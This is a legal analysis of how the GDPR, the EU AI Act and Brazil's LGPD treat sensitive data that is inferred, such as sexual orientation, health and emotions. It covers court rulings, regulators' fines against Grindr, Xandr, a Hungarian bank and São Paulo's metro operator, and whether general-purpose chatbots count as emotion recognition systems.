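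Recital 51, quoted in the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021), treats photographs as biometric data only when a specific technical process allows someone to identify or authenticate the person shown.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of an advertising screen that estimates the age and gender of passers-by in its guidelines on video devices. The screen doesn't process biometric data under Article 9 if it can't tell one individual from another, but it does if it recognises people when they come back. A shop that kept a record of each returning customer's moods would also be processing biometric data under Article 9.

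A face scan can produce special-category data even if it is not biometric data. If a shop uses software to infer from a customer's face that they are depressed, the shop holds health data about them.

### A partner's name

The leading case on inferred data arose from a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their private interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". An ethics commission published the declarations online. It sanctioned the applicant, known as OT, for failing to file one, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts. OT went to court in Vilnius, and that court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

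In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, decided in August 2022, the CJEU considered whether publishing the name of a declarant's partner meant publishing data about the declarant's sexual orientation. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but it usually indicates the partner's gender, from which a reader can work out the declarant's orientation.

The wording of Article 9 offered an argument against protecting the name. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions or beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might require a more direct link. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court rejected this reading because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others, which didn't fit the rest of the GDPR. Data qualified for protection if someone could work out the sensitive fact from it by comparison or deduction, which Pinsent Masons,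 another law firm, identifies as the central point of the ruling.

The deduction in this case was easy because the name of a same-sex spouse leaves little doubt about a person's sexual orientation. The commission would have published that name publicly online. The court had no reason to decide how likely an inference must be, or what happens if it is wrong. Its formal answer concerned only sexual orientation, although Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* interprets it as covering race, beliefs, politics, union membership and health too.

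### Wrong guesses and mixed data

The court addressed incorrect inferences in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had barred Facebook from linking users' accounts to data about their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. These included gay dating, political party and health sites, and Facebook could learn of a visit through tools such as its "Like" button.

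The court held that such data fall under Article 9 if they can reveal sensitive information about someone. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. A heterosexual journalist who visits a gay dating site for an article can therefore have the same protection as a gay man looking for a partner.

The court also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and can't separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. This is awkward for anyone who stores large numbers of messages, including developers who train models on them.

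The court held that visiting a website doesn't make the visit public, so Facebook couldn't use the exception for data that people have clearly made public. But it left the German judges to check whether Facebook's data could reveal sensitive information. Meta later withdrew its appeal, so they never had to decide this.

### Medicine that may be for someone else

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, involved an inference that was only probable. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the names, addresses and order details customers entered were health data, so the pharmacist needed their consent to process them.

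Someone who orders an antihistamine may have hay fever, or may be buying it for a child. The court held that such an order is health data even if there is only a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer. If it is for someone else, that person might be identifiable too, for example from the delivery address. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the court on the case, had taken the opposite view. He thought the orders allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health and so were not health data.

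That matters for AI because nearly every inference a model makes is probabilistic. Labelling an applicant "probably depressed" instead of "depressed" doesn't take the label outside Article 9. But the case involved a close link, since a medicine comes with a list of the conditions it treats. It doesn't follow that a weak statistical pattern, such as a slight tendency for people with depression to shop late at night, makes every late-night order health data.

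### Later rulings

On the same day, the court decided a case that the privacy activist Max Schrems had brought against Meta (C-446/21). Schrems had never put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile but saw adverts aimed at gay men. He had mentioned at a public event that he is gay. The court held that this statement might make that fact public, but that it didn't allow Meta to personalise adverts using other data about his orientation gathered from other apps and websites.

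In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, the court treated a false advert as special-category data under Article 9 about the woman it described. The advert, posted on a Romanian marketplace, presented her as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The court also held that the marketplace should have identified adverts containing such data before publishing them, and checked that the person posting was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. By the same logic, a false label of "gay" from a chatbot can be special-category data.

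### If almost everything is sensitive

One objection to *OT* is that Article 9 could now cover almost all personal data. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, a grocery order can suggest religion, and a photograph of someone wearing glasses reveals something about their eyesight. *OT* also applies to majority groups, so a wife's name on a man's form could be covered because it suggests that he is straight. Read literally, the ruling could apply to every company that keeps its employees' emergency contacts, since many people name their spouse. Requiring explicit consent for all of this would be a nuisance, and people tend to stop reading consent forms when they see them everywhere.

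One proposed limit is that data would become sensitive only if someone meant to draw or use the sensitive inference. The EDPB's video guidelines take this approach to ordinary security cameras. Footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically special-category data, but it becomes so if the operator processes it to deduce something about the person's health. Grindr relied on the same guidelines in Norway. The *Meta* ruling makes intention hard to defend as a general requirement, because the court held that the company's aim doesn't matter. A good reason to disregard the aim is that a leak of a dating site's visitor list does the same harm whatever the site meant to do with it.

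Another question is how certain an inference must be. In Wang and Kosinski's simulation, slightly more than half of the men whom the model rated most likely to be gay were not gay. A rule that protected only inferences more likely than not to be true would leave that list unprotected, although the list would be far more useful to a blackmailer than a random one. A high threshold would also impose lighter duties on users of less accurate software. But with no threshold, knowing that someone is a man would count as data about his sexual orientation, because it implies a small chance that he is gay.

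Context probably offers the best limit on which inferences count as special-category data. In its Grindr decision, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority distinguished cameras that happen to film something sensitive from cameras inside a mosque or a hospital cancer ward, where nearly every recording will foreseeably produce sensitive data, even if the operator cares only about security. This distinction fits the cases fairly well. A gay dating site and a pharmacy both handle information closely tied to a protected trait, whereas a list of emergency contacts reveals orientation only as a side effect. The distinction doesn't fit *OT* perfectly, because the Lithuanian form wasn't about orientation either, although it did require everyone to name a partner, for publication online.

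Under the UK regulator's guidance, an organisation that can infer a sensitive fact with reasonable certainty is likely to be processing special-category data. An educated guess doesn't count, even if it's correct. But an organisation that sets out to infer such a fact, or to treat people differently because of it, must follow the rules for special-category data however confident it is. For example, a surname on a customer list is ordinary data, but it becomes special-category data if a company uses it to pick out people it thinks are Muslim.

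Under the UK test, the landlord's chatbot query involves special-category data even if the chatbot guesses badly. The test is easier to apply than the EU's case law, and it excludes companies that hold data hinting at a sensitive trait but do nothing with them. But it protects people less than *Meta* does when nobody intended the inference. CJEU rulings since the end of 2020 don't bind UK courts, and a company in the EU can't rely on the UK guidance as a defence.

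### Grindr and the companies it shared data with

The main enforcement case on inferred orientation comes from Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. From July 2018 to April 2020, Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people, sent advertisers an identifier for the app along with users' IP addresses, location, age and gender. The advertisers had to infer anything about orientation from a person's use of Grindr.

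Grindr argued that being a user didn't reveal anyone's orientation, because a user could be gay, bisexual, pansexual or a curious heterosexual. The authority replied that Article 9 doesn't require the data to reveal a particular orientation. The app stores listed Grindr as a "gay chat" app, the press described it that way, and men looking for women didn't normally use it. Being a user therefore strongly indicated that someone belonged to a sexual minority. The authority also pointed to the possible harm to users, including asylum seekers who might have to return to countries that persecute gay people.

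Grindr also argued that many advertising companies "blind" themselves by hiding an app's name. The authority answered that Grindr couldn't rely on other companies to stop the data from spreading. Grindr had also undermined this argument by telling the authority earlier that advertisers were highly unlikely to buy space in an unknown app.

The authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million, about €6.5 million at the time, in December 2021. That was eight months before *OT*, so Norway had reached much the same interpretation without it. Grindr then lost three times:

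- In September 2023, the Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine. It found that users very likely had an orientation different from the majority's, according to Sourcepoint's *Norway DPA's privacy fine against Grindr affirmed on appeal*.
- In July 2024, the Oslo District Court agreed that being a registered user was information about a person's sexual relationships or orientation, as heise online's *Data protection* reported.
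- In October 2025, the Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed Grindr's appeal and found that Grindr had acted intentionally, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations*.

Grindr couldn't rely on consent, because people had to agree to have their data shared before they could use the app. The company did not appeal again, so the fine stands, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Norway* (2026).

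On 2 October 2026, the authority also fined Xandr NOK 92 million, or about €8.5 million. Xandr, an advertising technology company that Microsoft now owns, had received the data. The authority found that Xandr had processed at least users' advertising IDs, IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*. Xandr had relied on the consent Grindr collected, which was invalid. The authority held that each company jointly responsible for the processing must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers what it does with the data.

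Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that Xandr had argued it was only following Grindr's instructions. The authority found that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. Xandr could still appeal when the decision came out. If the reasoning holds, a company that buys a list of people likely to be gay can't leave Article 9 compliance to the seller.

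### The bank that measured its customers' moods

In a Hungarian case about inferred emotion, the regulator punished a bank without needing Article 9. The bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to find keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state from features such as pace, pitch and pauses. The software ranked the calls by how dissatisfied the customers seemed, so that staff could decide whom to call back.

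A Hungarian bank told callers that it was recording them, but not that software was analysing their emotions. It relied on its legitimate interests in improving quality and keeping customers as the legal basis for the analysis. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority rejected that basis, because the bank hadn't properly weighed those interests against the callers' rights or given callers a real chance to object. The bank's own assessment had described the processing as high-risk. The authority fined it HUF 250 million, roughly €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

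The bank was fined for breaching the GDPR's general rules, not Article 9. Those rules, which include fairness, transparency and the right to object, apply to any personal data, so a company that infers only anger still has to justify doing so and tell people about it. The bank might have been able to keep analysing emotions with better notices, a real opt-out and a stronger reason. If the software had labelled callers "depressed", the bank would also have needed an Article 9 exception, and its legitimate interests aren't one.

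### The attempt to narrow Article 9

The name "Digital Omnibus" covers two sets of changes. One amends the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, and does not change the GDPR's list of special categories. The other would amend the GDPR but is still a proposal.

A draft of that proposal leaked before the Commission published it. The draft would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal someone's health, beliefs, orientation or other listed traits, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Under the interpretation in Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, data about visits to a health clinic or a political website would have lost the protection, while a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept it. The lawyer Ruth Boardman, quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*,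 described the draft as a step back from *Lindenapotheke*.

The draft would have created a new problem for AI, because it was unclear whether an inferred label would still be protected. A man's messages about his weekend don't directly reveal his orientation, but a label of "gay" that software derives from them does. Digital Watch thought the draft would remove protection from data derived through profiling. Another possible reading was that it removed protection only from the messages, not the label. That reading would at least have protected the applicant once software had labelled them "probably gay", though not the applicant's data before the software ran.

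The Commission dropped the change, so the proposal it published on 19 November 2025 left the definition of special-category data as it was, according to *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025). The next day, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, was "quite relieved".

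The Commission did propose loosening the restrictions on sensitive data in AI development and use, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. This would add an exception to Article 9 without changing which data the article covers. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information could be personal data for a company able to identify the person but not for one that can't. Because Article 9 protects only personal data, the narrower definition could have weakened it indirectly. A company in Xandr's position might have argued that an advertising ID didn't let it identify anyone, so the link to Grindr was not sensitive data in its hands.

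The member states rejected that second change. Their October 2026 position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It does add provisions on using sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models. The European Parliament had yet to agree its own position before it could negotiate a final text with the Council, and in mid-November Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. In early December 2026, Article 9 and the court's broad interpretation of it therefore still apply in full.

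## Brazil: sensitive data, behavioural profiles and emotion analysis

If the employer in the phone interview were in São Paulo, no general AI law would restrict the software that scored the applicant, because Brazil's Congress is still working on one. The applicant would have to rely mainly on the data protection law, the LGPD, and on anti-discrimination rules. The LGPD treats sexual orientation, biometric data and indirect clues differently from the GDPR.

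### What counts as sensitive

Article 5(II) of *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), in the Câmara dos Deputados' updated text, defines sensitive personal data as data on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, membership of a trade union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health and sex life, plus genetic or biometric data linked to a natural person. Like the GDPR's list, it omits emotion, intent and personality. It also omits sexual orientation.

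As under the GDPR, a company's legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data but not sensitive data. To process sensitive data, the company needs specific, highlighted consent unless the processing is indispensable for one of a few purposes, such as meeting a legal obligation, providing healthcare or preventing fraud during identity checks.

Arakaki's *Análise facial e proteção de dados pessoais* quotes the legal scholar Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé, who points out that the LGPD doesn't settle whether its list of sensitive data is exhaustive. If the list is open, it could include emotions. Gama's undergraduate law thesis, *Privacidade emocional* (2026), argues that emotions belong to the most sensitive core of the rights that protect a person's personality. That is a good reason for Congress to add emotions to the list, but it doesn't show that Article 5 already includes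 them. The closed reading is more natural because Brazil's law lacks words like "such as", which Costa Rica and Panama use to introduce their lists.

### Does "sex life" include sexual orientation?

The legal scholars Fico and Nóbrega argue that the LGPD protects both sexual orientation and gender identity, although it names neither. Their main argument is that the law's phrase "sex life" should be read to include sexual orientation. Brazilian judges must apply statutes according to their social purpose and the common good, and the LGPD's stated aims include the free development of personality. The Constitution's principles include human dignity and the reduction of inequality. A reading that left gay people's orientation without special protection would be hard to reconcile with any of these principles.

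Fico and Nóbrega also point out that the GDPR uses "sexual orientation" and "sex life" loosely, since one recital mentions only the former and another only the latter. A 2021 guide by the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, and the country's top electoral court gives discrimination over sexual orientation as a possible result of misusing sensitive data. The guide doesn't interpret the phrase "sex life", but this example suggests that sexual orientation counts as sensitive data.

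Fico and Nóbrega also argue that "racial origin" in the LGPD should include sexual orientation and gender identity, based on two Supreme Federal Court rulings. In 2003 the court ruled eight to three against Siegfried Ellwanger, a publisher of antisemitic books. His lawyers had argued that Jews are not a race, so the constitutional rule that racism has no time limit for prosecution didn't apply. The majority answered that biological races don't exist among humans, and that racism means treating some groups as inferior. In 2019 the court extended this reasoning to homophobia and transphobia, which it held punishable under the racism law until Congress legislates.

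The ordinary meaning of "sex life" weighs against reading it to include sexual orientation. The term suggests what people do, and someone can be gay without having a sex life. Brazil's Congress passed the LGPD two years after the EU adopted the GDPR, which names both sex life and sexual orientation, so Congress may have left orientation out on purpose. Fico and Nóbrega anticipate this objection and reply that the law's purpose should outweigh its drafters' intent.

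The argument from "sex life" is stronger than the argument from race, which stretches the phrase "racial or ethnic *origin*" and relies on the 2019 ruling, a temporary solution to a gap in criminal law. The argument from race may also be too broad. If every group that others treat as inferior counted as a race, the LGPD's list of sensitive data would presumably cover former prisoners too, yet Fico and Nóbrega criticise the law for leaving out criminal records.

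An employer who rejects an applicant for being gay breaks the LGPD on either reading, because the law forbids processing any personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. The dispute matters more for a company that has not discriminated against anyone. An advertising firm that wants to infer which users are gay needs their consent if orientation is sensitive data, but might not need it otherwise.

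### Data that reveal something sensitive

Article 11(1) extends the rules on sensitive data to any processing of personal data that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar rule by interpretation in *OT* and later cases, but its rule doesn't require that the processing may cause harm.

Suppose a customer orders hay fever tablets from an online pharmacy. In the EU the order is health data, even though the tablets may be for someone else. In Brazil the pharmacy could accept that the order suggests hay fever but argue that it harms nobody for a shop to know this. That argument would fail if the customer had ordered an HIV test, since people with HIV can lose jobs and relationships when others find out. The customer wouldn't have to prove that harm had occurred, because it is enough that the processing "may" cause it.

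The harm also depends on who uses the data. The hay fever order is harmless in the pharmacy's records, but it could cause harm if the pharmacy sells it to a health insurer. A Brazilian company therefore has to decide whether its data is sensitive separately for each use. This avoids one of the main objections to the EU's approach, that nearly everything becomes sensitive. The drawback is that the company that wants to use the data is the first to judge whether the use is harmful.

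The customer could avoid the question of harm by arguing that a medicine order is itself health data and so falls directly under Article 5. This argument is stronger for an inferred label. If software writes "probably depressed" in someone's file, the file contains a statement about that person's health, and it shouldn't matter that the software inferred it from shopping habits. On this view, the harm condition applies mainly to raw data such as orders, messages and locations.

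The law is less clear when the inference is wrong, because a false guess doesn't, strictly speaking, "reveal" anything. The EU's court treats accuracy as irrelevant, and a Brazilian court would have good reason to do the same, since a person falsely labelled "HIV positive" can lose a job just as easily as one labelled correctly.

Fico and Nóbrega describe a possible gap in the Brazilian rule. A social network wants to show adverts to members of an ethnic group, including those who haven't stated their ethnicity. If it predicts their ethnicity from their location, it needs a legal basis for sensitive data. But it might reach exactly the same people by targeting their neighbourhoods without recording anyone's ethnicity, and it could then argue that it has revealed nothing and harmed nobody. This second approach would be harder to defend in the EU, because the company's aim doesn't affect whether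 the data are sensitive.

### Behavioural profiles and automated decisions

Article 12 generally excludes anonymised data from the law. Under its second paragraph, data used to build a particular person's behavioural profile may count as personal data if that person is identified. Read literally, this provision adds almost nothing, because data about an identified person are already personal data.

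Arakaki adopts a broader reading from the scholar Bruno Bioni, who considers a profile's consequences as well as whether it identifies someone. Suppose a shop's camera places a customer in the group "man, thirties, bored", and a screen then offers him a smaller discount than cheerful customers get. The shop never learns his name, but the profile has affected him personally, so Arakaki would apply the LGPD. The law would not apply on this reading if the shop only counted how many bored men came in each month and no decision affected any of them. This reading gives the paragraph a purpose and fits how companies use such software, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "if identified".

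Article 20 gives people the right to request review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing. It expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Labelling someone "emotionally unstable" closely fits that description. An employer might argue that a hiring decision wasn't solely automated because a manager read the applicant's score before choosing someone else. The applicant could reply that the score is itself a decision about personality, and that the software made it alone.

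The review doesn't have to involve a human. The 2018 law originally required human review, but the government removed the requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but the president vetoed that part of the bill. An employer could therefore claim to have reviewed the score by running the software again. This would do little to catch errors, because a model can give almost the same personality score each time and still be wrong.

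The right to an explanation in the same article may help the applicant more. On request, the controller must give clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, except for trade secrets. If the controller withholds information as a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

### The cameras on São Paulo's metro

The best-known Brazilian case on emotion analysis concerns ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. In 2018 it installed advertising panels with cameras, called "digital interactive doors", at seven stations. The American company AdMobilize developed the system, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. According to an expert opinion on the case by IRIS, a Brazilian research institute on the internet and society, the software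 detected faces, counted the people passing and estimated their emotions, gender and age group.

Idec, a consumer organisation, asked the court to ban the collection of passengers' biometric data without their consent, and to order compensation for the use of their images and at least R$100 million in collective damages. The court ordered ViaQuatro to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day, and later to cover them with stickers as well. The state's Public Defender's Office joined the case on Idec's side, and Instituto Alana, a children's rights group, took part as a friend of the court.

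ViaQuatro argued that it detected faces but didn't recognise them. It said the panels stored no images and produced only anonymous statistics, such as how long people looked at an advert and what emotions they showed.

Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled mostly for Idec in May 2021. According to the trial judgment, published by the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), ViaQuatro had to prove its claims about the system and hadn't. ViaQuatro relied on an expert report from a separate lawsuit that three individuals had brought against it and lost. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had no chance to question the expert. She also noted that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the cameras in the stations. ViaQuatro had never asked for an examination of its own cameras.

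The judge added that the outcome would be the same if the cameras really didn't recognise anyone. Even detecting a face without identifying its owner "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which would make the data sensitive and require consent. The panels had been installed before the LGPD applied, but the judge applied the law to ViaQuatro's future conduct.

Much of the judgment rests on other laws. The passengers didn't know that the cameras were analysing them, which violated their right to information under Brazil's consumer code. Using their images for profit without permission violated their rights over those images. Children were among the passengers, and the Constitution gives them special protection. The judge distinguished the panels, which served only advertisers, from security cameras, which protect passengers.

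The judge ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting images, sounds and other personal data through the panels without prior consent, and to pay R$100,000 in collective damages, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. The judge found no proof that ViaQuatro had shared, published or permanently stored the images, and feared that a much larger sum could harm the metro service or raise fares.

Both sides appealed (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo*, 2022). According to Idec (2023), the appeal court ruled against ViaQuatro again on 10 May 2023 and raised the damages to R$500,000, payable to a public fund. One of Idec's lawyers described the panels as "a kind of forced market research". ViaQuatro could still appeal then, and it is unclear whether the case went further.

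The EU's AI Act would probably treat the same panels more leniently. It wouldn't ban them, because passengers aren't workers or students, and for now the operator's main duty under the Act's emotion rules would be to put up a notice. The GDPR could still require more.

### Is a mood scan biometric data in Brazil?

The LGPD doesn't define biometric data, so the judge in the ViaQuatro case borrowed a definition from a 2019 decree on data sharing within the federal government. That definition covers measurable biological and behavioural characteristics that can be collected "for automated recognition", including face shape, voice and gait.

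Arakaki uses the same decree to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that "recognition" means establishing who someone is. On this view, software that sorts faces by age, gender and mood doesn't do that, so it doesn't process biometric data in the legal sense. If nobody could reasonably identify the people, the data may not be personal at all. But Arakaki accepts that a person can become identifiable if the software places them in enough narrow categories at once.

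Arakaki is probably right about the decree, since "recognition" usually refers to identity. But a decree on government data sharing doesn't bind a court interpreting the LGPD, and the LGPD's wording favours the judge. It requires only that the data be linked to a natural person, whereas the GDPR requires that the data be processed to identify someone uniquely. A mood scan of a known employee's face would meet the LGPD's condition even though nobody needs the scan to identify the employee. An unknown passenger is a harder case, because the link lasts only while the camera is processing the face.

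The clothing company Hering made much the same argument as ViaQuatro about a shop in São Paulo, where cameras estimated customers' gender, age group and mood to choose what to show on screens. Idec replied that detecting and recognising a face differed only in name. Arakaki reports that the national consumer authority, Senacon, fined Hering R$58,767 under consumer law and customers' rights over their images. Senacon didn't decide whether the data were personal, because the LGPD wasn't yet in force.

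So a Brazilian company that analyses its customers' faces can lose even if it wins the argument about biometric data. Those other grounds would be much less useful to the job applicant, because Brazil's consumer code doesn't protect applicants and a transcript contains no image.

### What the ANPD has done

The ANPD has paid more attention to software that identifies people than to software that infers their moods. Arakaki lists a 2024 study of facial recognition, an inspection of 23 football clubs that used it to sell tickets and admit fans, and a 2025 public consultation on biometric data. Biometric data are also on the authority's regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. A resulting rule that defined biometric data under the LGPD could settle the disagreement between Arakaki and the judge.

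In January 2025 the ANPD also stopped the company behind the World project from paying Brazilians to have their irises scanned, because payment could distort their consent. If emotion analysis needs consent, a shop that offered a discount for a mood scan might face the same objection, especially where customers need the money.

The authority has also acted against a company that trained AI models on people's posts. But none of these measures establishes whether an inferred emotion is sensitive data, or whether "sex life" includes sexual orientation.

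### Emotional analysis in advertising to children

Brazil's clearest rule on emotion analysis is in Law 15.211 of 2025, known as the ECA Digital, which protects children and adolescents online. Article 22 forbids companies to use profiling or "emotional analysis" to target commercial advertising at anyone under 18. The law took effect in March 2026, and the ANPD enforces it. Fines can reach 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation.

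Unlike the AI Act's emotion rules, this ban isn't limited to biometric data. A platform breaks the ban if it infers that a girl feels ugly, whether from her messages or her face, and then shows her adverts for diet products. It can't avoid the ban by getting consent from her or her parents, because Article 22 has no exception for consent.

The ban also covers only commercial advertising, so it doesn't stop a game from detecting that a child is getting bored and making the next level more exciting to keep them playing. Other duties in the same law, such as those on safe design, might prevent this. The law applies only to digital products and services that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use, and that people access individually at a distance, such as apps and online games. ViaQuatro's panels, which children passed every day, would probably fall outside it.

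### The AI bill

The Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. The Senate's version lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so it would be legal, even at work and in schools, but subject to additional duties such as impact assessments. Software that screens job applicants is on the same list whatever kind of data it uses, so the bill would cover both the recording and the transcript in the hiring case.

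The entry on emotions is awkwardly worded. It refers to biometric identification and authentication systems for recognising emotions, and excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity. A company like ViaQuatro could argue that its panels are not on the list because they neither identify nor authenticate anyone. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, since most emotion recognition works without identifying or authenticating people.

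The entry also omits biometric categorisation. The original 2023 bill would have required companies to inform people exposed to either emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The Senate's version has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on inferring sexual orientation from a face, so protection against such software would still depend largely on the meaning of "sex life" in the LGPD.

The Senate's version is stricter than the AI Act on crime prediction. It would ban AI that assesses people's personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending, without limiting the ban to predictions based "solely" on such information.

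All of this could still change in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said the member responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill together with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). If the Chamber amends the text, the bill must go back to the Senate.

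## Whether a general-purpose model counts as an emotion recognition system

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, and a general-purpose product has no single purpose. A model on its own is never an emotion recognition system, but a chatbot built on the model can be one, depending on whose purpose counts. For example, a manager can ask a chatbot that accepts audio whether an employee sounds angry on a recorded call, and many such chatbots will answer. The manager's employer probably breaks the workplace ban regardless of what the chatbot's developer intended, but the developer's own position is much less certain.

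### Models and the products built on them

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A company that publishes only a model therefore can't break the Act's ban on emotion recognition, even if the model is very good at recognising anger.

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as a system based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes, directly or as part of other systems. An all-round chatbot clearly fits this definition. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on transparency also distinguish systems from models, applying the notice duties to general-purpose systems but not to the models they are based on.

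It is harder to tell whether a developer supplies a model or a system when it sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. The European Commission counts API access as one way of placing a system on the market, so the lack of a chat window doesn't prove that a developer supplies only a model. A developer that releases a model for download has a stronger argument, because whoever turns the model into a product becomes the provider of that system. The Act can still apply to a complete system released under an open-source licence, because its open-source exemption excludes banned and high-risk systems.

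### What the Commission expects of developers and users

Section 2.7 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines applies the bans to every AI system, including general-purpose ones. Deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass the safeguards its provider built in. An employer does both by rewording a blocked request until a chatbot rates an employee's mood.

The Commission is vaguer about providers. It tells them not to market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. It expects effective, verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. It also expects providers to exclude banned uses in their terms and to give customers suitable instructions.

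The Commission asks less of providers when it comes to emotion inference. In its example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer is using it on employees or has a medical reason. That provider can exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions. If it learns, through a report or its own checks, that a customer is breaking the ban, it has to act. The Commission accepts some monitoring for misuse, but not general monitoring of what customers do.

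Developers have to do more about manipulation than about emotion recognition, because the ban on manipulation covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those designed to do so. A chatbot can therefore break the ban even if nobody intended it to. Developers can also test a chatbot for manipulation before release, but they can't find out by testing it which customers plan to use it to infer their staff's emotions.

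The legal basis for the provider's duty to prevent foreseeable misuse is weak. The Commission infers this duty because the bans cover placing a system on the market as well as using it. That shows that a provider can breach the emotion ban, but not that foreseeable misuse is enough for a breach. The emotion ban also lacks the foreseeability test that lawmakers wrote into the ban on non-consensual intimate images. A developer facing a fine could cite the Commission's view that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are high.

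### Purpose, capability or use

An authority could decide whether the emotion rules cover a chatbot by looking at what its provider says it is for, what it can do when it goes on sale, or what someone does with it.

Classifying a system by its provider's purpose fits the Act's structure best. The definition covers systems "for the purpose of" inferring emotions or intentions, and the high-risk list covers systems intended for emotion recognition. Hupont and Gómez used the example of a camera that takes a picture only when everyone is smiling to show how a provider might document its purpose. Their sample documentation limits the camera to entertainment and leisure, and lists monitoring emotions at work as a misuse. They mention a Beijing office that made workers smile at an AI camera to get through the front doors. It seems fair that such documentation should protect a camera's maker from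 the consequences of an office's decision to use it that way. But if the maker's purpose also determined whether the ban applied to the employer, employers could avoid the ban by choosing tools sold for something else.

The ban's wording doesn't require that result. It covers "the use of AI systems to infer emotions", and "to infer emotions" can describe either the systems or the use. If it describes the use, the employer's aim is enough for the ban to apply. The definition of an emotion recognition system also uses "purpose", not "intended purpose", which is the Act's term for the use that a provider specifies.

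The argument that capability is enough rests mainly on footnote 152 of the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines list "AI system to infer emotions" as one condition of the ban, and the footnote adds that a technology "capable of inferring emotions" also meets this condition when a provider places it on the market. The wording of the ban gives this some support, because it mentions a "specific purpose" for putting a system into service but not for placing one on the market. Such a rule would also prevent a vendor from avoiding the ban by selling employers an emotion detector without saying what it was for.

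Taken literally, though, the footnote would cover almost any chatbot that accepts audio. The Act has no accuracy threshold, so a model that picks the right emotion a third of the time can still infer emotions. That literal reading is hard to reconcile with section 2.7, where the Commission lets the provider of a capable system rely largely on its terms and instructions. One line in a non-binding document is also weak authority for such a large extension of the ban. Horiuchi, whose proposed rule covers far more kinds of data than the AI Act, still considers general technical capability insufficient.

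It makes more sense to read the footnote more narrowly, as relaxing only one of the ban's four conditions. The provider must still be supplying the system for work or education. An "interview assistant" that analyses recordings of applicants meets that condition even if its marketing never mentions emotions, but a chatbot offered to everyone doesn't obviously meet it. The footnote would then stop vendors from disguising workplace products, but it wouldn't ban general chatbots.

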